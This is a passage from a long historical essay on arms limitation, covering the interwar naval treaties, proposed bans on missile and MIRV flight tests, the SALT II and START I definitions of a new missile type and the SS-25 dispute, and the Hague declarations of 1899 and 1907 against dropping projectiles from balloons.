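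Those ceilings were not very tight. The Naval Submarine League, an American association, considers that the interwar conferences placed no meaningful restrictions on submarines. The American *Gato* class of the Second World War, for example, was only about three-quarters of the permitted size. But navies had reasons besides the treaties to build submarines. German submarines had devastated British merchant shipping in the First World War, and every navy had drawn conclusions from that.

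Carriers are a harder case for Bull, because the treaties did control them. Britain and the United States could each have 135,000 tons of carriers and Japan 81,000, and the treaties also limited each ship. Any money and talent that moved from battleships to carriers therefore went to another limited type.

The military historian John Kuehn argues that the Washington treaty helped American naval innovation. In an interview about his book *Agents of Innovation* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2009), he rejects the view, which he attributes to the naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison, that the treaty's effect was uniformly negative. Kuehn studies the General Board, a panel of senior officers with great influence over the design of the fleet, which in 1922 wrote a naval policy based explicitly on the treaty. He credits the treaty's constraints with helping to produce modernised battleships, floating dry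 docks, plans for new kinds of aviation ships and successful long-range submarines. Pearlman (2010), reviewing the book, finds that Kuehn proves this counterintuitive case "hands down".

Evidence from the time supports such a link. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, reports that in 1925 the navy's chief of operations, Edward Eberle, recommended longer-range submarines, more carrier aviation, modernised battleships and 8-inch cruisers to compensate for the lack of forward bases in the Pacific. The treaty had prohibited new fortifications and naval bases on most Pacific islands, including the American-held Philippines and Guam. In a war with Japan, the fleet would have to take its repair and supply facilities with it.

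But that was a limit on bases, and Kuehn gives it particular weight. A treaty with the same ceilings on ships but no restriction on bases would have given the Americans much less reason to build floating docks or long-range submarines. His main aviation example, the flying-deck cruiser, is also weak, because the US Navy studied the idea but never built one. The ship would have combined a cruiser's guns with a deck for aircraft, and the 1930 treaty allowed landing decks on up to a quarter of a navy's cruiser tonnage.

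Carriers would probably have come anyway. Britain had completed one with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and the Washington treaty described all carriers then existing or under construction as experimental. Aircraft were improving quickly, for civilian as well as military reasons. By 1925 the American admiral William Sims was writing that "the fast carrier is the capital ship of the future" (quoted in *Carrier Evolution IV*).

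A comparison between navies also suggests that the treaty was not decisive. Van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, examines how technology, operations and organisation interacted as carrier aviation succeeded in the US Navy and did less well in the Royal Navy. The two navies had the same carrier allowance, so the treaty cannot easily explain the difference. Hone and Mandeles (1987), in *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies*, note that the British, American and Japanese navies had to absorb new technology under both smaller budgets and arms treaties. A shortage of money could have encouraged some of the same ingenuity as a shortage of tonnage.

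The treaty helped carriers most clearly by freeing large hulls for conversion. Without it, the United States would probably have finished *Lexington* and *Saratoga* as battle cruisers rather than carriers. The first American carrier, *Langley*, was a slow converted coal ship. From late 1927 the US fleet could practise with two large, fast carriers, years before it would probably have ordered such ships new. Japan also converted two unfinished capital ships, *Akagi* and *Kaga*.

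The treaty held carriers back in other ways. The two conversions, declared at 33,000 tons each, left the US Navy with 69,000 tons of its allowance. It planned to divide this among five ships of 13,800 tons each, but the first, *Ranger*, turned out to be too small, and the later carriers were larger.

The treaties capped the calibre of a carrier's guns, which was a reasonable way to stop a navy from building a battleship with a flight deck, but they did not limit aircraft, which were a carrier's main weapons. Aircraft could gain range, speed and bomb load without using up any of the ship's tonnage allowance. A carrier of 1927 could therefore become much more dangerous by 1941 at the same tonnage. This was a larger gap in the treaties than any of the tricks with displacement.

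### Battleship growth and naval innovation

Battleship development slowed, at least in the size of ships and how often new ones were begun. After *Nelson* and *Rodney*, which Britain laid down in 1922, no signatory began another capital ship until France started the relatively small *Dunkerque* ten years later. Italy followed with two 35,000-ton ships in 1934, and France began one the next year. Maurer concludes that for 15 years the treaties kept navies from building the giant battleships planned for the 1920s race. The *Iowa* class, which the United States began in 1940, was designed to weigh 45,000 tons, less than the battle cruisers Britain had planned in 1921.

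Battleships grew again once the limits ended. Japan laid down *Yamato* in 1937, the first year the treaties no longer bound it. The ship displaced about 64,000 tons and had 18.1-inch guns. Japan's ambitions partly explain the ship, but the British and American designs of 1921 show that pressure for larger ships also existed outside Japan and before the treaties.

Tight budgets might have stopped the battleships anyway. Maurer cites Bruce Berkowitz's argument that domestic politics ruled out heavy spending and that the Washington treaty may have been irrelevant. Maurer replies that agreement was far from certain and that many of the ships were already under construction. He estimates that with another year's work, seven more of the American ships would probably have been over half complete and harder to scrap. Britain expected to build at least eight capital ships in response. Naval Gazing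 doubts that the British and American governments would have tolerated another arms race, and suggests that their fleets would not have been significantly larger without the treaties. Budgets might have cut the number of new battleships, but the few that were built would probably have been well above 35,000 tons.

Navies kept improving their older battleships. The United States and Japan used the reconstruction clause extensively, and by the early 1930s many American officers believed their battle fleet had become better than Britain's. Navies also argued over whether the treaty let them raise old guns higher to fire farther. The United States at first thought this was a forbidden change to the mounting. Britain disagreed, and the Americans eventually adopted the British reading. The ceilings therefore slowed the growth of battleships much more than they slowed gunnery or protection against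 air attack.

The treaties slowed battleship development but do not seem to have slowed naval innovation as a whole. Between 1922 and the Second World War, navies acquired large carriers, much better naval aircraft and submarines able to operate across an ocean. Building fewer battleships probably freed money and effort for this work, although governments kept part of the savings by cutting their naval budgets in the 1920s. Maurer judges that the cruiser competition was much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race would have been.

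The effect also varied from navy to navy. Dingman concludes that treaty and budget limits encouraged American admirals to innovate but reinforced the conservatism of British ones. Britain nevertheless laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage in the 1920s as the United States and Japan together. He thinks the struggle over ratios kept Japanese admirals focused on a single decisive battle. They spent too much on *Yamato* and its sister ship and neglected the anti-submarine forces that might have protected their merchant fleet.

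The holiday also affected Britain's ability to build battleships after it ended. Admiral David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, warned in 1921 that shipyards would lose their capacity if they stood idle, and wanted slow, continuous construction instead. Naval Gazing judges that the holiday, once extended to fifteen years, did terrible damage to Britain's private battleship industry. When Britain began to rearm in the 1930s, it first had to rebuild some of the industry's capacity.

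## Limits on new missile types and flight tests

Long-range missiles have to fly thousands of kilometres in tests, and rivals can follow them by radar. This gave governments a way to limit missiles that they had not had with battleships, because a navy could test a new gun or engine without foreigners noticing. American officials studied a ban on flight tests in early 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM).

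### The American study of a flight-test ban, 1958–60

President Eisenhower approved the study in January 1958. The chemist George Kistiakowsky led a group drawn from Eisenhower's science advisers and the CIA, which met in March. James Lay of the National Security Council then circulated the group's conclusions in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (1958).

The group believed that existing US intelligence systems outside the Soviet bloc, with some expansion and new techniques, would almost certainly detect any Soviet long-range rocket that left the atmosphere. But observers could not reliably tell a missile test from a space launch. Even if inspectors examined each rocket before launch, a "peaceful" flight could give missile designers most or all of the data they needed.

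A ban on missile tests alone would therefore have left a large gap. The group concluded that monitors could fully check a ban on all large rockets, including space launchers, and that it would freeze missile development near its existing state. Such a ban would also have ended space exploration within months of the first satellite. A less drastic option was to have an international or joint US-Soviet agency carry out all space launches, which could keep the flow of military information fairly low.

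Under any of these bans, a state could keep building missiles it had already tested. The group warned that the Soviet Union could assemble a large force if it had a working ICBM when the ban began. The group expected such a force to deteriorate, because the Soviet military could not fly missiles to check their quality or train crews.

The group had instructions not to consider how a ban would affect each side's military position. Charles Coolidge, who led a disarmament study for the State and Defense Departments, examined that question in early 1960. In his report, attached to *Letter From Gates to Herter*, he argued that the effect would depend on timing. The United States might have finished all the testing it needed when a ban took effect, while the Soviet Union would be left with its cumbersome and inaccurate first-generation missiles. But if the American programme ran late, the ban would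 leave the United States with "soft" missiles that an attacker could easily destroy. Coolidge thought this danger outweighed the possible advantage and advised waiting until the country had enough well-protected missiles. He also wanted to know whether space launches would make a ban largely meaningless.

State Department staff wanted to negotiate a halt to long-range missile tests immediately. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected. In *Memorandum From Twining to Gates*, Twining (1960) told the defence secretary that suspending missile tests was not a proper subject for negotiation. The Chiefs would accept only advance notice of launches. Coolidge's preferred timing for a ban would have required the United States to give up little and the Soviet Union to give up a lot, so Moscow would have had little reason to agree.

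### The proposals to stop MIRV tests

The same timing problem arose again ten years later with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. A reentry vehicle is a warhead in a shell that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere. A missile with MIRVs carries several on a dispenser. After the main rocket stages burn out, the dispenser steers towards one target and releases a warhead, then changes course and releases the next.

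MIRVs made a first strike more tempting. If an attacker aims two warheads at each enemy missile silo, it needs two single-warhead missiles to destroy one enemy missile, but one missile with ten warheads can threaten five silos.

MIRVs were easier to control during testing than after deployment, because radar can follow a dispenser as it manoeuvres, but a satellite cannot count the warheads on a missile in a closed silo. The General Advisory Committee of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, chaired by John McCloy, therefore suggested adding a flight-test ban to a Soviet proposal on MIRVs. According to a document in the National Security Archive, the committee's studies indicated that the United States could monitor such a ban well enough.

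The two governments' proposals in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) were much less promising. In spring 1970 the American delegation proposed to ban MIRV tests and deployment but not production, which would have let the United States build and store a weapon that the Soviet Union had never tested. It also demanded inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet delegation proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests, which would have let Soviet engineers catch up.

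The United States first flew MIRVs in August 1968. SALT was due to begin that autumn but started only in late 1969. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* notes that American engineers used the delay to test MIRVs successfully and make them ready for deployment, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. A test ban in 1968 would have stopped both programmes early, but by 1970 it would mainly have stopped the Soviet one.

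Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, later gave several reasons for going ahead with MIRVs. In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* (1983), he recalled that they were the only funded strategic offensive programme that could counter the Soviet build-up. He also said that the administration doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American ones, and that Moscow had ignored American hints about discussing a ban. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, called Kissinger's accounts "a bit disingenuous" in Arms Control Wonk (2009) and asked why anyone would merely hint about something so important. He preferred the version of the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who wrote that the Americans made little effort to discuss MIRVs because theirs were ready and the Soviet Union had not begun testing.

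In *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016), Krepon argues that hard-liners in both capitals wanted MIRVs and arranged the talks so that nobody would negotiate a ban. He does not consider verification decisive, since the United States could have monitored a flight-test ban without inspectors on Soviet soil. Soviet factories were producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year, and Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, considered MIRVs a cheap response that Congress would pay for. Kissinger's aide William Hyland called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I, but he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a ban and a sharp limit on missile defences, and then won Soviet agreement.

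The American lead did not last. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a history of the decision, finds that Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how fast the Soviet MIRV programme would move. *The Limits of Arm Control* (Asman, 1983), a critical study of SALT for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that from 1974–75 the Soviet Union replaced the single-warhead SS-9 with the SS-18, which carried eight to ten warheads. The four-warhead SS-17 and six-warhead SS-19 replaced the single-warhead SS-11. According to Krepon, MIRVs pushed the superpowers' arsenals past 10,000 warheads.

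A flight-test ban in 1970 would not by itself have prevented all of this, because the United States could still have put MIRVs on its Minuteman III missiles, as it began to do that year. But Soviet engineers would have had to deploy a complicated dispenser without testing it on a missile flight, or practise with satellite launches. The ban might well have kept most Soviet missiles to one warhead for years, which would have served American interests better than the lead that Nixon and Kissinger chose to keep.

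### How SALT II defined a new missile

Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty on 18 June 1979. By then both sides had MIRVs, and the negotiators tried to restrict the next generation of missiles. The Carter administration first proposed a ban on all new types of ICBM, but the Soviet Union refused. The treaty text, published by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed each side to flight-test and deploy one new type, a light ICBM no heavier than the Soviet SS-19, the heaviest light ICBM already in service.

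To enforce this new-type limit, the two sides had to agree where modification ended and a new missile began. Under SALT II an ICBM was a new type if it differed in any of these ways from the missiles that either side had flown by 1 May 1979:

- a different number of stages, or a change between liquid and solid propellant in any stage
- a difference of more than five per cent in length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight

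Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile. Throw-weight is its payload: the reentry vehicles, the equipment that aims and releases them, and decoys or other aids for getting past missile defences. The percentage difference is

difference = (new value − old value) ÷ old value × 100

The table applies the rule to a hypothetical missile whose designers have made it slightly longer and given it more efficient engines.

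| Property | Existing missile | Range within five per cent | Modified missile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 m | 19–21 m | 20.8 m | 4% |
| Largest diameter | 1.8 m | 1.71–1.89 m | 1.8 m | 0% |
| Launch-weight | 50,000 kg | 47,500–52,500 kg | 52,000 kg | 4% |
| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 950–1,050 kg | 1,100 kg | 10% |

The extra 100 kilograms of payload make it a new type, even though it would look almost identical to the original. The limits on size and weight also worked together. A missile five per cent longer and five per cent wider has almost 16 per cent more volume (1.05 × 1.05 × 1.05 ≈ 1.16), but the launch-weight limit prevented designers from filling that space with fuel. A state could not add five per cent every few years, because new missiles were always compared with those of 1979.

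Reductions of more than five per cent also made a missile a new type, unless they came from carrying fewer warheads or decoys, with correspondingly less fuel. A small single-warhead missile could therefore be a forbidden new type, although it would be less suited to a first strike than the large missiles already in service.

The definition of a new type left out accuracy, guidance and the explosive power of warheads, so engineers could fit a much better guidance system to an old missile without creating a new type. From 1979 the United States put warheads with about twice the explosive power on many of its Minuteman IIIs. The new-type limit also did not cover submarine missiles, although the treaty capped their size.

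Designers of the one permitted new ICBM had 25 launches to settle its dimensions, or fewer if deployment began sooner. The number of stages and the types of propellant could not change after the first flight. During the last twelve of those launches, no measured property could vary by more than ten per cent between any two launches, and after that each had to stay within five per cent of its final value. The negotiators evidently expected about 25 flights to be enough to develop a missile, which is several times the number of nuclear tests that American designers typically used for a new warhead.

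### Caps on warheads

Satellites could not count the warheads on a missile in its silo, so SALT II based its warhead limits on flight tests. The treaty barred each existing type of ICBM from carrying more warheads than the largest number it had flown with by May 1979.

| Missile | Maximum number of warheads |
|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US) | 3 |
| SS-17 (Soviet) | 4 |
| SS-19 (Soviet) | 6 |
| SS-18 (Soviet) | 10 |
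| One new ICBM for each side | 10 |
| Any submarine missile | 14 |

Minuteman III was an exception. The United States had tested it with seven reentry vehicles but never deployed it with more than three, and promised not to exceed three. A new ICBM could carry no more warheads than it had flown with in its development tests.

Two other rules blocked ways around the caps. A state could not fit an existing multiple-warhead ICBM with reentry vehicles lighter than those it had already tested on that type, which made it harder to divide the same payload among more warheads. It also could not use a flight test to practise extra releases. If an SS-18's dispenser made eleven separate aiming manoeuvres, the flight was a violation even if the dispenser released only ten warheads.

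The Soviet Union also promised not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, a light solid-fuel ICBM, and not to make its third stage. The shorter-range SS-20, which SALT II did not limit, used the SS-16's first two stages. Without the ban on the third stage, Soviet factories could have stockpiled third stages for converting SS-20s into SS-16s.

### Encrypted test data

A five per cent rule requires good measurements, and neither government published its missiles' weights. Each relied heavily on telemetry, the performance data that a test missile radios to the ground. The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) describes 40 to 60 channels on a typical flight. The Soviet Union had encrypted some of these channels since the mid-1970s.

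American negotiators tried for years to restrict the encryption of flight-test telemetry. US interception methods were so secret that the government forbade the negotiators to mention encryption until a Soviet negotiator brought it up. The Americans did not seek a complete ban because they thought Moscow would refuse. SALT II let each side encrypt its telemetry, except when this "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

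The clause gave neither side a clear test for when encryption was a violation. Data on a missile's fuel flow and acceleration help an observer calculate its throw-weight, so encrypting those data would probably be a violation. But to prove a violation, the observer might have to reveal which channels it could intercept and what it had learned from them. American negotiators conceded that deciding when encryption went too far was a "judgment call".

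Soviet encryption increased sharply around 1981. Ralph Earle, the last head of the American SALT II delegation, thought this happened because Washington had made clear that it would not ratify the treaty. The Soviet government maintained that its encryption stayed within the permitted range. Encryption was heaviest on a new missile that the Americans called the SS-25.

### The dispute over the SS-25

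In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, a large missile with multiple warheads, and declared it the one new type it was allowed. In early 1983 it also began testing the SS-25, which had a single warhead and travelled on a truck. Moscow said this was a modernised SS-13, a solid-fuel missile from the 1960s. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 per cent greater, ten times the permitted difference.

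Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, answered that the Americans had underestimated the throw-weight of the SS-13 and overestimated that of the SS-25. The errors had to be large for the SS-25 to come within the five per cent limit. Even if the SS-13 could carry 20 per cent more than the Americans believed, the SS-25 would have had to carry about 16 per cent less than they estimated. Disagreement over which equipment to count as payload could explain some of the gap, and the treaty gave no agreed weights for either missile.

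Later Soviet figures make Akhromeyev's claim hard to believe. In the data the two countries exchanged for the 1991 START I treaty, Moscow listed a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 kilograms for the SS-25, or 67 per cent more. START I had its own rules for measuring throw-weight, so these figures do not strictly settle the question under SALT II. But for Akhromeyev's claim to be true, the difference in rules would have to account for nearly all of the gap.

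The Reagan administration's second charge, based on data from one test, was that the SS-25's warhead was too light. If an existing type of ICBM carried one warhead and a device for aiming it, SALT II required the warhead to weigh at least half the missile's throw-weight. A missile with a 1,000-kilogram payload, for example, needed a warhead of at least 500 kilograms. A 300-kilogram warhead would have left enough spare capacity to add more warheads later.

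This rule covered only existing types, so it applied to the SS-25 only if the missile was a modernised SS-13. Washington could therefore argue that the SS-25 broke the treaty whether or not it counted as a new type. In a message to Congress, published by the Reagan Library (1985), President Reagan reported violations of the one-new-type limit, the ICBM modernisation provision and the encryption clause. Akhromeyev's argument would also have helped against the modernisation charge, because the same warhead makes up a larger share of a smaller payload.

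Some American experts doubted the charges at the time. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reported that the definition was imprecise and that some analysts thought a loophole might allow the missile. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 1984 that Washington could prove few, if any, of its charges. It added that the treaty would expire at the end of 1985, so the most Moscow could gain was a few years' head start on a second ICBM.

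### Missiles under the treaty, and its end in 1986

The United States used its allowance for the MX, a ten-warhead missile that first flew in 1983 and entered service in 1986. It also began work on a second new ICBM, the small single-warhead Midgetman. This did not violate SALT II, because the limit applied only to flight tests and deployment, and Midgetman was still far from its first flight. At sea, the United States developed the Trident II and the Soviet Union introduced the SS-N-20 and SS-N-23.

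The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both governments said they would observe it as long as the other did. Reagan ended this policy on 27 May 1986. He named Soviet violations as his main reason in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the Office of the Historian. By June 1986 the Soviet Union had deployed 72 SS-25s, according to the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger.

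The United States itself exceeded one of the treaty's numerical limits on 28 November 1986, when it deployed its 131st bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles. This took it over the combined ceiling of 1,320 for such bombers and launchers of multiple-warhead missiles. It was now also free to test a second new type of ICBM, but it did not fly Midgetman until 1989 and cancelled it in 1992.

### START I's looser definition

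START I also defined new types of missile and generally allowed them, but it banned new heavy ICBMs. The definition mainly determined how many warheads to count for each missile.

| Property | New type under SALT II | New type under START I |
|---|---|---|
| Stages and propellant | Different number of stages or type of propellant | Same rule |
| Length | More than 5% | 10% or more, for the first stage or for the missile without its front section |
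| Diameter | More than 5% | 5% or more, for the first stage |
| Launch-weight | More than 5% | 10% or more |
| Throw-weight | More than 5% | 21% or more, if the length of the first stage also changes by 5% or more |

The modified missile in the earlier example, with ten per cent more throw-weight, would be a new type under SALT II but not under START I. The START I definition depends more on the size of the rocket stages, which inspectors could measure, and a better engine alone would not usually create a new type.

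START I also replaced SALT II's rule on the weight of single warheads with a counting rule. For a new type with one warhead, the parties divided 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight by the weight of its lightest reentry vehicle. If the result was more than one, they rounded it down and counted at least that many warheads. A missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms and a 150-kilogram reentry vehicle gives 400 ÷ 150, or about 2.7, so it would count as having at least two warheads. The country that owned it could keep the missile, but it would use up more of the country's warhead allowance.

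START I was also much stricter about encryption. With a few exceptions, it banned encrypting telemetry and required the two sides to exchange recordings of the telemetry from each flight. These rules would have made arguments like the one over the SS-13's payload much easier to resolve.

### Whether SALT II slowed modernisation

SALT II mostly confirmed plans that the two governments had already made. The Washington Post reports that the negotiators limited each side to one new missile type so that the United States could proceed with the MX and the Soviet Union with either a multiple-warhead or a single-warhead missile. Earle called the restriction only "a gesture" towards the limits on quality that Washington had wanted. Asman cites the Senate Armed Services Committee's view that the limit was "meaningless".

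Asman also blames SALT for delaying the MX. But SALT II expressly allowed that missile, and the missile's opponents in Congress nearly got it cancelled for other reasons. Arguments over where to base the MX took up much of the time between the treaty and the missile's deployment.

The limit did require the Soviet Union to choose between two missiles it wanted, one with multiple warheads and one with a single warhead. It built both anyway, and the treaty may have influenced the design of the single-warhead missile, the SS-25, more than its timing. If the Soviet government meant to present the SS-25 as a modification of the SS-13, its designers had good reason to keep the older missile's three solid-fuel stages and approximate dimensions.

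The warhead caps may have restrained more. The SS-18 could have lifted more than ten warheads, and the Soviet Union had 308 of these missiles, so adding one warhead to each would have added 308 to its arsenal. Yet START I still counted the SS-18 at ten, five years after the United States had abandoned SALT II. Soviet leaders may never have wanted more, or may have held back because they expected a new treaty.

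Reagan's directive forecast flight tests of at least three new Soviet ICBMs within three years. Two were versions of the SS-24 and SS-25, and the third was a replacement for the SS-18. Although the administration had an interest in making the Soviet programme look threatening, its forecast suggests steady modernisation rather than a rush of designs that SALT II had been holding back. Carter's original proposal would have been a much stronger brake, because it would have prevented flight tests of the MX, SS-24 and SS-25.

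## The 1899 ban on dropping projectiles from balloons

The first international ban on bombing from the air came before anyone had an aircraft that could bomb effectively, whereas SALT II restricted missiles that both sides had already flown. Delegates from 26 countries agreed to the ban in July 1899 at a peace conference in The Hague, which Tsar Nicholas II of Russia had called to halt the growth of armaments.

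*Declaration (IV,1)* (1899) prohibited "the launching of projectiles and explosives from balloons" for five years. It also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", which would include aeroplanes. The ban applied only in wars between parties to the declaration, and it stopped applying if a non-party joined either side.

### Balloons and airships in 1899

Armies in 1899 mainly used tethered balloons, from which observers could watch the enemy and direct artillery. A free balloon went wherever the wind took it. Ted Richard, a US military lawyer, describes early attempts at bombing in the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026). When Austria besieged Venice in 1849, it sent paper balloons carrying explosives towards the city. They did little damage, and some drifted back and exploded over the Austrians.

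Inventors hoped to use engines to steer balloons. In 1893 Count Ferdinand von Zeppelin wrote to the German army's chief of staff that his planned airship could drop bombs as well as observe and carry loads, according to Warren (2022). His first airship flew in July 1900, a year after the conference. The delegates therefore had good reason to expect steerable airships, but they could only guess how accurate or useful these would be.

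### The limits that the great powers refused

Besides a ban on bombing from balloons, Russia had proposed to stop armies and navies from adopting new kinds of firearms and stronger explosives. According to the historian William Hull's *The Two Hague Conferences* (1908), a French admiral objected that a "new type" of cannon was only an old type, gradually improved. The SALT II negotiators faced the same difficulty eighty years later. In 1899, Russia went on to suggest limiting naval guns to a calibre of 17 inches. Seven states voted for this on condition that everyone agreed, but the United States, Germany and Italy voted against it.

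The delegates also rejected a freeze on field guns and, by twelve votes to nine, a ban on new high explosives. On automatic rifles, nine states voted for a ban, six voted against and six abstained. Captain William Crozier, a US Army ordnance officer and delegate, thought this vote especially revealing because the technology was nearly ready but no country had adopted it. Russia was the only great power in favour, and Crozier concluded that no other great power would accept limits on improvements that made weapons more efficient. Frederick Holls reprinted Crozier's official report, which contains this conclusion, in *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (1900).

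Bombing from balloons was easier to give up because, as Richard notes, governments generally saw no significant military use for it.

### Crozier's case for a time limit

A subcommittee first voted almost unanimously for a permanent ban. A Dutch general, Den Beer Poortugael, feared that balloons might drop gas on troops who had no way to protect themselves, which seemed to him close to treachery. A French general warned that bombs might hit civilians. Crozier also voted for the permanent ban, but a week later he proposed limiting it to five years.

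He agreed that the balloons of 1899 should be banned. They could not be steered and could carry little, and their explosives would fall "like useless hailstones" on soldiers and civilians alike. But he thought a later machine might be able to decide a battle by striking at its critical point. This would concentrate destruction where it mattered, spare people elsewhere, and perhaps end the war sooner. A permanent ban could therefore prevent the use of a weapon more humane than those still allowed.

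Since nobody had experience with such machines, Crozier wanted governments to decide only for the near future. If later aircraft still had the same faults, he said, "there will still be time to extend the prohibition". France and Britain supported him. Russia sought a ten-year ban but failed, and the full committee then unanimously accepted five years.

Crozier presented this as a humanitarian argument, but it also suited his government. He had told the conference that the United States did not think limits on military inventions helped peace, and in his report he welcomed the "liberty of action" that the time limit preserved.

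### Expiry in 1905 and renewal in 1907

The Dutch government, which keeps the official list of parties, lists the ban in its Treaty Database under *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* as taking effect on 4 September 1900 and ending on 4 September 1905. Hull counted the ban's five years from the signing and put the end in July 1904. A fixed end date in the text would have avoided the confusion.

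Russia and Japan were both parties to the ban when they went to war in 1904. It expired the day before they signed their peace treaty, so it covered almost the whole war. Neither side is known to have bombed from a balloon. But neither had an airship capable of doing much damage, so their compliance is weak evidence that the ban restrained them.

By the second Hague conference in 1907, airships could steer. According to Hull, delegates heard reports that the French prime minister and war minister had flown around Paris for two hours in the airship *La Patrie*. The ministers had decided to form airship units to work with the forts on the German frontier.

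Belgium proposed another five-year ban. Britain suggested extending it until the end of a third peace conference. Its delegate, Lord Reay, argued that war on land and at sea was enough. The conference agreed by 29 votes to eight, with seven abstentions. France, Germany and Russia were among the eight that voted against.

Germany had first supported renewal on condition that everyone else did. Hull thought French opposition probably led Germany to vote no. Japan abstained because the great powers disagreed. Its delegates saw little use in promising restraint towards some countries when Japan would have to keep perfecting air warfare against others.

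| | 1899 declaration | 1907 declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Five years | Until the end of a third peace conference |
| Took effect | 4 September 1900 | 27 November 1909 |
| Ended | 4 September 1905 | Has not ended |
| Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan | All ratified | None joined |
| Britain | Did not join | Ratified |

*The Laws of Armed Conflicts* (Schindler and Toman, 1988) attributes the great powers' new caution to the progress of aviation between the conferences. Richard adds that France was then the leading air power, while Britain and the United States had negligible military air programmes. When Britain and the United States ratified the 1907 declaration, they were giving up a weapon in which they were behind.

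The conference also considered regulating bombing aircraft instead of banning them. Italy proposed allowing bombing only from steerable airships with military crews, which would have addressed Crozier's complaint about drifting balloons. *Peace Conference*, a newspaper report from August 1907, records a vote of 21 to eight in favour of the proposal. Italy later withdrew it and accepted a French amendment to Article 25 of the rules on land warfare. The amendment extended the article's existing ban on bombarding undefended towns to bombardment by any means, including from the air. It did not restrict the choice of aircraft or bombs.

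### Libya and the First World War

On 1 November 1911, during Italy's war with Turkey over Libya, the Italian pilot Giulio Gavotti threw four small bombs by hand from an aeroplane onto a camp at Ain Zara. He saw no effect from the last three. The following March, a newspaper reported that a bomb from an Italian airship had killed four civilians and wounded ten in the town of Zanzour.

*The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey*, a 1912 editorial in the American Journal of International Law, left open whether the report was true but examined whether such an attack would be legal. The 1899 ban had expired. Italy had not signed the 1907 declaration, so the declaration did not bind Turkey in this war either. According to the editorial, only the general rules of war applied, including the protection of undefended towns.

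The declaration was also irrelevant in the First World War, because Germany, France and Russia had not joined the declaration. German airships bombed British cities. The third peace conference, which Hull had expected after about seven years, never met.

### How Crozier's forecast turned out

Crozier was right about drifting balloons. In the Second World War Japan launched about 9,000 bomb-carrying balloons towards North America. Most never arrived, and the rest came down anywhere from the Aleutian Islands to northern Mexico. They killed six people, a woman and five children on an outing in Oregon. Britain sent balloons with trailing wires and incendiaries into Germany. One attack badly damaged the power supply in Leipzig, but other balloons landed in Sweden and Switzerland, and one cut off the electricity in the English town of Ipswich.

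His hopes for a more discriminating machine fared much worse. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, notes that airships proved very vulnerable in the opening stages of the First World War. Aeroplanes did attack battlefield targets beyond artillery range, much as he had imagined. But air forces also bombed cities, on a vast scale in the Second World War. Guided bombs made much greater precision possible about seventy years after the conference, though even accurate bombing spares civilians only if commanders choose to spare them.

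The weakest part of his argument was the idea that governments could simply extend the ban later. By the 1907 review, delegates knew that airships could fly where their crews chose, which gave governments a reason to want the weapon. But nobody had yet bombed anyone from a powered aircraft, so the delegates could judge the danger to civilians little better than in 1899.

### A treaty that has not expired

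The 1907 declaration is still formally in force because it was set to expire at the close of a conference that never took place. The Dutch Treaty Database lists no country as having renounced it. Ethiopia joined in August 1935, two months before Italy invaded and bombed it, and gained no protection because Italy was not a party. Fiji, newly independent, confirmed in 1973 that the declaration still applied to it.

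The US Army gave the declaration little weight. Its 1940 field manual said the declaration had "comparatively slight value" and did not restrict modern aircraft attacking armed forces or defended places. In 1942 the War Department announced that it would not observe the declaration, which did not bind the United States in that war anyway. The Pentagon's current manual lists it among documents of mainly historical interest.

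Ukraine has recently used balloons with satellite-navigation triggers to drop explosives on Russia, but neither country is a party to the 1899 declaration. The United States and China are both parties, so the ban might apply to a war between them if no non-party joined in. Richard notes that nobody knows whether Beijing considers itself bound by a promise made under the Chinese empire. He recommends that Washington use the declaration's withdrawal procedure to remove the doubt.

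### Why the ban left designers free

The 1899 declaration banned only the act of dropping projectiles from balloons in wartime. A government that obeyed it could still build a bombing airship, stock bombs for it and practise dropping them. In early 1903, while the ban was in force, *Military Balloons* reported that the aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont had offered his airships to the French government for military use.

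A ban on use can still discourage development if an army sees no point in paying for a weapon it is not allowed to use, but this ban was too short to have that effect. Zeppelin's first flight had come seven years after his letter. A project started in 1900 would probably not have produced a useful bomber by 1905, so even a government that meant to keep its promise had no reason to delay the work. The ban also would not apply in a war with a country that had not joined it, which gave governments a reason to continue.

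It is hard to find any air programme that the ban delayed. France, Germany and Russia were bound from 1900 to 1905, and by 1907 they had the strongest or fastest-growing programmes. Britain was not bound in those years and had almost nothing. After 1909 Britain was bound and the other three were not, yet by 1913 all of them except perhaps Russia were holding bombing exercises, and British crews were experimenting with bombsights, as crews elsewhere were. Other causes, such as Britain's reliance on its navy, may explain much of the difference between the countries.

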